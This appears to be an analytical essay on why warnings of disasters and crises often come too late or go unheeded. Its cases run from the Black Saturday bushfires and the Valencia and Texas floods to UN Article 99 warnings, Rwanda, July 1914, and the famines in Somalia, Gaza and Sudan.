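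*Community safety during the 2009 Australian 'Black Saturday' bushfires* (Whittaker and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of survivors from 1,314 affected households. Just over half of respondents had stayed to defend their homes, about 43% had left, and only about 4% had sheltered without defending anything. If those shares are roughly right for everyone in the fires' path, people who sheltered passively made up a large share of the dead despite being a small share of the population. The comparison is rough, because the dead couldn't reply and some people who began by defending a house may have ended up sheltering in it. It still suggests that sheltering passively was much more dangerous than staying to fight the fire, though those who stayed to fight were probably also fitter and better prepared.

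Sheltering is therefore a last resort. A fire front usually passes within minutes, and a house that hasn't yet caught fire can protect people from the heat for that long. But embers may already have lit the roof space, and anyone who stays inside too long may die in the burning house after the front has gone. People need to keep checking for small fires, stay near a door that leads outside, and move onto burnt ground when the house is no longer safe. In a study of sheltering on Black Saturday, Whittaker, Blanchi and colleagues (2017) found that many people had chosen the bathroom, which often has no outside door and gives a poor view of the fire.

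The Royal Commission criticised late and missing warnings on the day, and Australian fire services have since changed what they tell people. In an emergency warning issued too late for people to leave, they may now say so and tell people to take shelter immediately.

An invented example shows why the advice should change as a fire approaches. Suppose that leaving three hours before the fire arrives carries a 0.1% risk of death, leaving ten minutes before carries a 10% risk, and sheltering carries a 2% risk. Telling people to leave is right with three hours to go, but with ten minutes to go, anyone who follows that instruction would have been safer sheltering. A household that received no warning might have sheltered by default, so a late warning with an outdated instruction can be worse than no warning.

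A "too late to leave" warning is also hard to get right for a whole district. The fire may be ten minutes from one street and an hour from another, and a family with a clear road and a packed car may have more time than their neighbours. Officials have to choose one boundary for the message, so some people on each side of it will get the wrong advice.

People seem to resent late fire alerts more than late earthquake alerts. In *From fire to fault*, Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. People who had to evacuate after a late alert or none were the least satisfied with the official phone alerts. Respondents most trusted an app that mapped the fire, which also helps people judge whether they still have time to leave.

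### Drawing a trigger line for a wildfire

Officials can avoid much of this by deciding in advance how close a fire may come before people leave. *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Trigger Points Using Fire Spread Modeling and GIS* (Cova, Dennison and colleagues, 2005) describes a method for doing so. A computer model estimates how long a fire would take to spread between neighbouring squares on a map. The method then works backwards from the community to find every square from which a fire could arrive before an evacuation was complete. The edge of that area is the trigger line, which serves the same purpose as V1, the speed by which a pilot must decide whether to abort a takeoff.

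Suppose a village needs three hours to evacuate: half an hour for officials to confirm a fire and decide, half an hour to reach every household, and two hours to clear the roads. The last 2 km before the village are forest, where a fire would spread at 1 km/h, and beyond that is dry grass, where it would spread at 6 km/h. A fire would take two hours to cross the forest. In the remaining hour it could cross 6 km of grass, so the point of no return on that side is 8 km from the village.

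The line moves a long way when conditions change. If a stronger wind doubles both speeds, the fire crosses the forest in one hour and then spreads through grass for two hours at 12 km/h, so the line moves out to 26 km. On the sheltered side, where a fire would spread against the wind at 0.2 km/h, 600 metres is enough. A circle drawn at an average distance would be far too close on one side and farther out than necessary on the other.

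Suppose a fire starts 5 km away on an ordinary day, already inside the line. It will arrive in two and a half hours, half an hour before a full evacuation could finish. If officials had agreed beforehand to evacuate for any fire within a given distance, they wouldn't need the first half hour, and the evacuation would just fit. A fire that starts 3 km away arrives in two hours and ten minutes, which is too soon even for the quicker plan. Officials can then evacuate the streets with the longest way to go and direct others to a prepared shelter.

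The calculation has no safety margin, and real planners would add one. Its weakest assumption is that the fire spreads from each square to the next. On Black Saturday, the wind carried burning bark many kilometres ahead of the main fires, where it started new ones, so a fire could be inside a trigger line without having crossed it.

### Valencia and the Texas Hill Country

The responses to two recent floods failed at different points. In the first, officials had alarming information for several hours before they sent a general alert to phones. In the second, forecasters sent the alert hours ahead, but too few people moved.

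On 29 October 2024, extreme rain fell inland of the Spanish city of Valencia. Water ran down normally dry channels, including the Poyo ravine, into towns south of the city where little or no rain was falling. More than 220 people died in the province.

| Local time, 29 October 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 07:30 | Spain's weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level |
| 12:20 | The regional emergency centre alerts towns along the Poyo ravine |
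| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 18:43 | The river authority reports a flow of 1,686 cubic metres a second in the ravine |
| By about 19:00 | Floodwater is running through the streets of Paiporta and neighbouring towns |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to phones across the province |

The phone alert reached Paiporta more than an hour after the danger. The regional government has blamed the river authority, which didn't send a specific report on the ravine between 16:13, when the flow was falling, and 18:43. The national government has replied that the region was responsible for the alert and had had a red weather warning since the morning. Even if the 18:43 report had been the first sign of trouble, officials took nearly an hour and a half after it to send the alert.

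The content of the message was also a problem. The government told people to avoid travelling in the province, but many of those who died were on the ground floor of their homes or had gone down to a garage to rescue a car. They needed to be told to go upstairs, which takes a minute or two and which some could still have done even that late. In an order of March 2025, the judge leading the criminal investigation described the alert as late and mistaken. She considered that the deaths could have been avoided, though nobody could have prevented the damage to property.

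More than 130 people died in the Texas floods of July 2025, most of them in Kerr County, where the Guadalupe River flooded at night on a holiday weekend. The dead included 27 girls and counsellors at a summer camp.

| Local time, 3–4 July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:18, 3 July | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch that includes Kerr County |
| 01:14, 4 July | It issues a flash flood warning, which also goes to phones |
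| 04:03 | It raises the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 04:22 | A firefighter asks the county's dispatchers to send a local phone alert |
| About 04:30 | The river at Hunt has risen by more than 20 feet |
| 05:34 | The National Weather Service issues an emergency for the river from Hunt downstream |

The warning at 01:14 gave people beside the river at Hunt, Texas, two hours or more before the most dangerous rise. Walking to higher ground takes minutes, so there was enough time to escape. But most people were asleep, phone coverage in the hills is patchy, and the river had no sirens there. Some residents didn't receive the county's own alert until an hour or more after a firefighter had asked for it. The county's emergency coordinator testified to state legislators on 31 July that he had been ill and asleep through the early hours. In September 2025 Texas passed laws that require better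 emergency plans at youth camps and provide for flood sirens.

Neither timeline shows how many people an earlier or clearer alert would have saved. In Valencia, some people would have gone down to their garages whatever the message. In Texas, a siren at 01:14 might have made people leave the riverside, or they might have gone back to bed because many earlier warnings had not been followed by a flood. Investigators can establish when officials knew enough to act and what they could still have done then. To estimate how many people died because of the delay, they would also need to know what each person would have done if warned earlier.

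## Case histories of wars and famines

Someone who hears a flood alert can often reach safety by going upstairs. But warnings of war and famine go mostly to governments and aid agencies, which must decide whether to spend money or risk soldiers for people somewhere else. They take weeks or months to respond, and spend much of that time deciding. Researchers can't randomly assign warnings to wars, so the evidence comes from individual case histories.

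### Warnings by UN Secretaries-General

Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any threat to peace before the Security Council. Members of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had been too embarrassed to accuse a neighbour of planning an attack while there was still time to stop it, so the Charter's drafters wanted an official free to speak sooner.

Dorn found that UN Secretaries-General had rarely used their power under Article 99 of the UN Charter to warn the Security Council of threats to peace. They intervened in more than 100 conflicts but formally invoked the article only three times, over the Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989. The Congo and Lebanon warnings came too late to prevent the conflicts, and students had already held the American embassy in Tehran for three weeks when the Iran warning came. On more than a dozen other occasions,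 Secretaries-General gave similar warnings without formally invoking the article, usually late as well. In most conflicts, they gave no warning.

The late warnings had mixed results. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Trygve Lie learned of the attack from an American official and addressed the Council more than twelve hours after it began. UN observers in Korea had confirmed the American account, which helped the Council decide whether to believe it. In 1959, Dag Hammarskjöld asked for an urgent meeting about Laos, which claimed that Vietnam had attacked it. A UN committee found the claim exaggerated, and the UN sent no force. During the Iran crisis, Kurt Waldheim flew to Tehran with a four-point proposal, which the Iranians rejected.

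The Congo is the best candidate for a late warning. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960 and fell into chaos within days, and Belgium sent in paratroopers. On 12 July the Congolese government asked Hammarskjöld for military help. He took the matter to the Security Council the next evening, and it authorised a force that grew to almost 20,000 troops. His warning came too late to prevent the breakdown of order, but it was early for the larger war that might have followed, because the superpowers backed opposing factions and Hammarskjöld also wanted to stop other countries from sending troops. This may be why Dorn calls the Congo warning late in one place and lists it among the early ones in another.

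Hammarskjöld could move so fast because he had been learning about the Congo for six months. He toured Africa in January and found the colony ill-prepared for self-government. He then sent his deputy, Ralph Bunche, to the independence ceremonies with a deliberately vague brief. Bunche, who was held at gunpoint, cabled back what he saw. This did not prevent the crisis, but it helped the UN understand it faster. Dorn proposes making early warning one part of a larger UN information service that also supports crisis managers and peace negotiators.

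In East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, an earlier warning achieved nothing. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a bloody campaign to suppress the independence movement, and millions of people fled to India. On 20 July U Thant sent the UN Security Council a confidential memorandum saying that the conflict could spread across the subcontinent. When the Council's members ignored the memorandum, he published it. The Council met in emergency session only after India and Pakistan had gone to war on 3 December. The memorandum had reached its members four and a half months before the war, within the one to six months that Dorn considers desirable. But neither India nor Pakistan wanted the UN to intervene politically, and each had the support of a superpower.

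Macedonia is the usual example of successful early action. In the autumn of 1992, its president, Kiro Gligorov, asked the UN for help before any fighting started. The country had just left Yugoslavia, and several neighbours had claims on its territory or its people. The UN put monitors along the border, and no neighbour invaded, although nobody knows whether one would have without them. The monitors left in 1999 after China vetoed an extension. In 2001, after the fighting in Kosovo, ethnic Albanian rebels fought the government for several months. The danger of war was therefore real, but it came from a rebellion rather than the invasion the monitors were there to deter.

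The government's consent explains these results better than lead time does, since a late warning brought thousands of troops and an early one brought nothing. The governments of the Congo and Macedonia asked for help, whereas Pakistan's was responsible for much of the killing and wanted the UN to stay out. Three cases are too few to prove this, but U Thant reasoned the same way. He thought invoking Article 99 was useless when the Council had no real chance of agreeing on anything.

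The most recent use of Article 99 of the UN Charter was on 6 December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, when António Guterres warned the Security Council that the humanitarian system there was at severe risk of collapse. Two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. Guterres's letter came too late to prevent the war, but about twenty months before monitors confirmed a famine in Gaza in August 2025.

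### Why leaders don't act on warnings

George and Holl (1997) suggest in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* that taking a warning seriously forces leaders to decide what to do about it. If every option looks bad, they will be tempted to put the decision off and ask for more evidence. A more accurate forecast may then make no difference, because they need a warning that also shows them what they can do. This fits decision theory, in which a forecast has no value to someone who sees only one possible action.

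Richard Betts made a related argument in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980). Countries that suffer a surprise attack usually had plenty of evidence that it was coming, but their leaders didn't believe it or responded too slowly. The leaders often had sensible reasons, since calling up an army is expensive and may provoke the attack it is meant to defend against, and earlier warnings may not have been followed by an attack.

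In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness, at considerable cost, for an attack that didn't come. Early on 6 October, a well-placed source reported that Egypt and Syria would attack at sunset. They attacked at two in the afternoon, about ten hours after the message. Israel needed at least two days to mobilise its reserves fully, so the warning came too late to put the army in place, but it let the government start calling up reserves that morning, several hours sooner than it could have otherwise.

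If George and Holl are right, advisers can do a good deal by attaching workable options to their warnings. Betts gives more reason for pessimism, because a government that has acted on several false alarms may reasonably hesitate over the next warning, even if its options are laid out perfectly. Such a government may do better to prepare for being surprised.

### Rwanda before and during the killing

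The UN had a warning of the Rwandan genocide nearly three months before it began. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant inside a militia linked to the ruling party. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 in twenty minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw.

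Dallaire wanted to seize a store of weapons. His warning met George and Holl's condition, since it came with a specific act that he was ready to carry out within days. Headquarters refused, saying that a raid went beyond his mandate, and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president and three foreign embassies. His superiors refused because they feared the risk to a small force, three months after American soldiers had died in Somalia. Dallaire's cable also said that the informant might be setting a trap, which made refusing easier.

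Nobody can tell whether the raid would have prevented the genocide. Losing one weapons store might have delayed the militias or hardly mattered, and much of the killing was done with machetes. But the raid was an option, and it would have tested whether the informant was telling the truth.

The killing began on the night of 6 April, after somebody shot down the president's plane. The next day soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its troops, much as the informant had said. France, Belgium and Italy flew in soldiers to evacuate foreigners, then withdrew those soldiers. On 21 April the Security Council cut the UN force to 270. On 17 May it authorised 5,500, but few of them had arrived by July, when rebels drove out the government responsible for the killing. At least half a million people had died in about a hundred days.

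Experts disagree about how much outsiders could still have done in Rwanda after 6 April. Scott Feil's *Preventing Genocide* (1998), which drew on a panel of senior officers, concluded that about 5,000 capable troops could have changed the outcome greatly if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April. Alan Kuperman argued in *Rwanda in Retrospect* (2000) that Washington couldn't have known about a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and that moving a large force to central Africa takes weeks. By his estimate, even a big American intervention ordered on that date would have saved about 125,000 of some 500,000 Tutsi victims. Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda, replied that officials knew much sooner and that a smaller force acting at once could have done a great deal.

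Part of this disagreement is about which troops could have intervened. Kuperman counts from a decision in Washington and includes the time needed to fly troops in, while his critics point to the European soldiers who were already at Kigali airport in the first week. Both sides think that many of the people still alive could have been saved. Even by Kuperman's figures, acting on the late warning could have saved up to 125,000 lives.

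In Kigali, about 2,000 people took refuge at a technical school where Belgian peacekeepers were based. The Belgians left on 11 April, and soldiers and militiamen killed most of the refugees within hours. At the city's main stadium, where peacekeepers remained, thousands survived. The comparison is imperfect because the front line ran near the stadium and shelling killed some people inside. But it suggests that a few hundred soldiers could still protect people well after the genocide had begun.

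### Systems that start late

Monitoring has improved a good deal since 1994, but OECD's *Preventing Violence, War and State Collapse* judged that the world was still hardly in a position to avoid another Rwanda. *Warning Without Response*, a more recent New York University analysis by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, finds that people often activate warning systems when a crisis is already imminent and de-escalation is the only workable option. Officials demand certainty before they act, and tend not to acknowledge a threat until violence disrupts programmes they already run. Sometimes nobody nearby has the staff or money to respond. A system may also detect violence without revealing its causes, so nobody knows which response would help.

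They recommend that agencies agree beforehand on the conditions that will start a response, as fire services do with trigger lines. But a trigger is harder to set for a war than for a fire, because a government may try hard to keep its country off a list of places at risk.

De-escalation is still an option and may be a good one. Monnier and colleagues quote an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that haven't yet had a conflict, and as much as $103 in countries that have. If that is right, spending on prevention can do more good after a war than before one, perhaps because a country that has just had a war is more likely to have another. This doesn't justify waiting, because by then the first war has already done its damage.

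### July 1914

Leaders may also believe they have run out of time when they haven't. The outbreak of the First World War is the classic case, though historians still disagree about it.

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July. The next day Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed the mobilisation plans, which depended on thousands of trains running in a fixed order. Once one power had started, the others thought they would lose if they waited. Stephen Van Evera argued in 1984 that leaders rushed to gain a few days because they greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first.

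In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg rejected the idea that leaders lost control of the crisis. On 29 July the German chancellor had warned Russia that further mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war could then hardly be prevented. The Russian foreign minister therefore knew what he was risking when he asked the tsar for general mobilisation the next day, but he had concluded that war was coming anyway. On this view, the warning arrived in time and the Russians understood it but chose to go ahead. Others, such as Jack Levy, accept that the leaders made real choices but think military plans had left them few good options.

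Germany's mobilisation plan was more rigid than Russia's. A mobilised Russian army could wait behind its border, and the tsar promised that it would do nothing provocative while talks continued. For Germany, mobilising meant war, because its plan required troops to attack the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days so that Germany could defeat France before Russia was ready.

On 1 August a message from London seemed to promise that Britain would keep France neutral, and the Kaiser told his chief of staff, Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The message turned out to be a misunderstanding, so nobody tested his claim. After the war Hermann von Staab, the general who had run the railway section, published a book arguing that he could have moved most of the army east within about two weeks.

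If Staab was right, the option existed and only Moltke's belief closed it, much as a soft point of no return depends on will. If Moltke was right, the option had closed long before the crisis. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east, which left it with only one plan ready for a war with Russia. The officers who dropped the other plan probably saw this as a way to reduce paperwork. By the summer of 1914, a warning could still have persuaded the Kaiser to wait, but it couldn't have provided a second deployment timetable.

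### Somalia, 2010–2012

Famines develop over months, which ought to make them easier to prevent than wars. In Somalia, forecasters saw one coming for almost a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Forecasters predict poor rains |
| October 2010 | Deaths start to rise above the usual level |
| March 2011 | Forecasters warn specifically of famine |
| May 2011 | Extra deaths exceed 20,000 a month |
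| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions of the south |
| August–September 2011 | The UN declares famine in more regions as aid increases |
| February 2012 | The UN declares the famine over |

FEWS NET, a famine-warning network funded by the United States, and its partners issued the forecasts. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) traces the first of them, and FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records the specific warning in March. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) concludes that the aid system stayed inactive while warnings accumulated for a year.

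Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimate that the emergency caused 258,000 additional deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. The estimate combines some 200 household surveys with a statistical model for the places and months that no survey covered. Other assumptions about the normal death rate give totals as low as 143,000.

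The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia* reports that 120,000 people, 47% of the total, had died by the time famine was declared on 20 July. *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years*, a summary by LSHTM, where Checchi worked, reports that deaths peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August. If both figures are right, about 40,000 people died before May and about 80,000 between the start of May and the declaration. So roughly 85% of the deaths were still to come when forecasters warned in March of famine.

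If aid took two months to reach people, aid ordered at the end of March would have arrived before about 190,000 of the deaths, and aid ordered on 20 July before about 85,000. These are upper limits on the number of deaths aid could have prevented, because no relief operation reaches everyone. They also depend on the estimate of early deaths, which is the least certain part because surveys missed most of the period before May 2011.

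More forecasting probably wouldn't have brought help to Somalia sooner in 2011. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* lists five conditions for a timely response that weren't in place: presence on the ground, access, money, the capacity to operate and legal protection. The armed group al-Shabab controlled much of the south and kept out most food aid, and agencies feared prosecution under anti-terrorism laws if any aid reached the group. An official at FEWS NET told reporters that the world had got used to levels of hunger in Somalia that it would have found unacceptable elsewhere.

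According to The Independent's *Somalia*, the famine declaration triggered the international response, and in August the United States eased the legal restrictions on aid groups. Deaths then fell quickly. But epidemics also subsided in late 2011, and an unusually good harvest at the start of 2012 made food affordable again. Checchi and Robinson say the data can't show how much of the fall in deaths was due to aid.

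For farming and herding families in the south, with some fighting nearby, no epidemic, and wages that bought very little grain, their model's coefficients imply about 1.3 deaths per 10,000 people a day where the World Food Programme (WFP) was working and about 2.0 where it wasn't. The places the WFP had left were also more dangerous in other ways, so aid may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is large, and it appears in the conditions where one would expect food aid to matter most.

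### What declaring famine changes

A famine declaration can't be an early warning, because the definition requires people to be dying already. The Los Angeles Times' *Famine is gripping two regions of war-torn Sudan* (2025) describes the three thresholds set by the IPC, the body that classifies famines. At least one household in five must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. In a district of 100,000 people, that is 20 deaths a day, compared with five to eight at the normal rate for southern Somalia.

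The IPC's lower phases are meant to prompt earlier action. But in Somalia, as Checchi and Robinson point out, most aid arrived only after conditions had reached the highest phase, famine. Donors were in effect waiting to act until much of the harm had already happened.

The IPC has confirmed famine several times since 2024, and what followed depended mainly on whether aid could get in. It confirmed famine in Gaza in August 2025, and a ceasefire that October let in much more food. By November 2026, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026), UN agencies had lowered their alert level, although they still expected about two-thirds of the population to face crisis levels of hunger. Many things added to the pressure for a ceasefire, possibly including the declaration. The recovery shows that it wasn't too late to help most people in Gaza when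 the IPC confirmed the famine.

The first famine declaration of Sudan's current war came in August 2024, but the fighting continued and more declarations followed. In November 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in the towns of El Fasher and Kadugli. The RSF, a paramilitary force, had captured El Fasher a week earlier after an 18-month siege. UN News' *Famine tightens grip on Sudan, with civilians trapped and aid blocked* (2025) reported that the city was still sealed off and that donors had funded 28% of that year's aid plan. The announcement did not open a road for the people trapped inside, but it may have been more useful to the 20 other areas the IPC listed as at risk, where there was still time to prevent a famine.

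Funding was also slow to arrive in Sudan. The UN's 2026 plan for the country had received 5.5% of its funding when the IPC issued an alert about two more districts early that year, according to Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World’s Worst Hunger Crisis* (2026). That was partly because the year had just begun, but by 8 October the plan was still less than half funded.

By then the IPC was struggling to determine where there was a famine. In October 2026, surveys of two camps in South Darfur found that 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished, both above the famine threshold (UN News, *Sudan*, 2026). But the IPC's review committee didn't have enough survey data for a full analysis. Fighting that keeps food out of a district also stops surveyors from getting in, and an official quoted in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026)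 said that aid cuts were undermining data collection as well. Donors who wait for a formal declaration may therefore take longest to help the places in most trouble.

Even this late, some actions, such as treating malnutrition, work very quickly. By August 2026, only 26% of the Sudanese children expected to need treatment for severe malnutrition with medical complications had received it. Without treatment, as many as two-thirds of such children could die. For every 1,000 children expected to need treatment, 740 went without, and up to about 490 of those could die.

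### Judging these cases afterwards

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tense situations turn into wars, and an alarming cable precedes 18 of those wars and 196 of the situations that end quietly. A historian who studies the 20 wars will find an alarming cable in 90% of them and may think officials were blind. But an official who received one of the 214 cables faced a chance of war of about 8%. Dallaire's cable deserved more attention than it got because it was so specific and checking it would have taken little effort. That argument relies only on what people knew in January 1994, which makes it fairer than one based on the genocide that followed.

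Historians also write more about failures than successes, because a war that didn't happen leaves little to study. Somalia came close to famine again in 2017 and 2022, and both times agencies delivered a great deal of food before any famine was declared, and none was. Those years get far less attention than 2011, though they were only partial successes. Researchers estimated that the drought caused 43,000 extra deaths in 2022 alone. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and the 2022 drought is a good example.

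Estimates of what an earlier response would have achieved are the weakest part of any case history. In 2011 the UN warned that the Somali famine could kill about three times as many people as it eventually did, according to Marketplace's *Report estimates 260,000 died in Somalia famine* (2013). An aid official interviewed for the article thought the late response had made a real difference. If the UN accurately forecast what would happen without help, then aid, the harvest and the end of the epidemics together saved about half a million people. If its figure was too high, they may have saved far fewer. We can't check, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.
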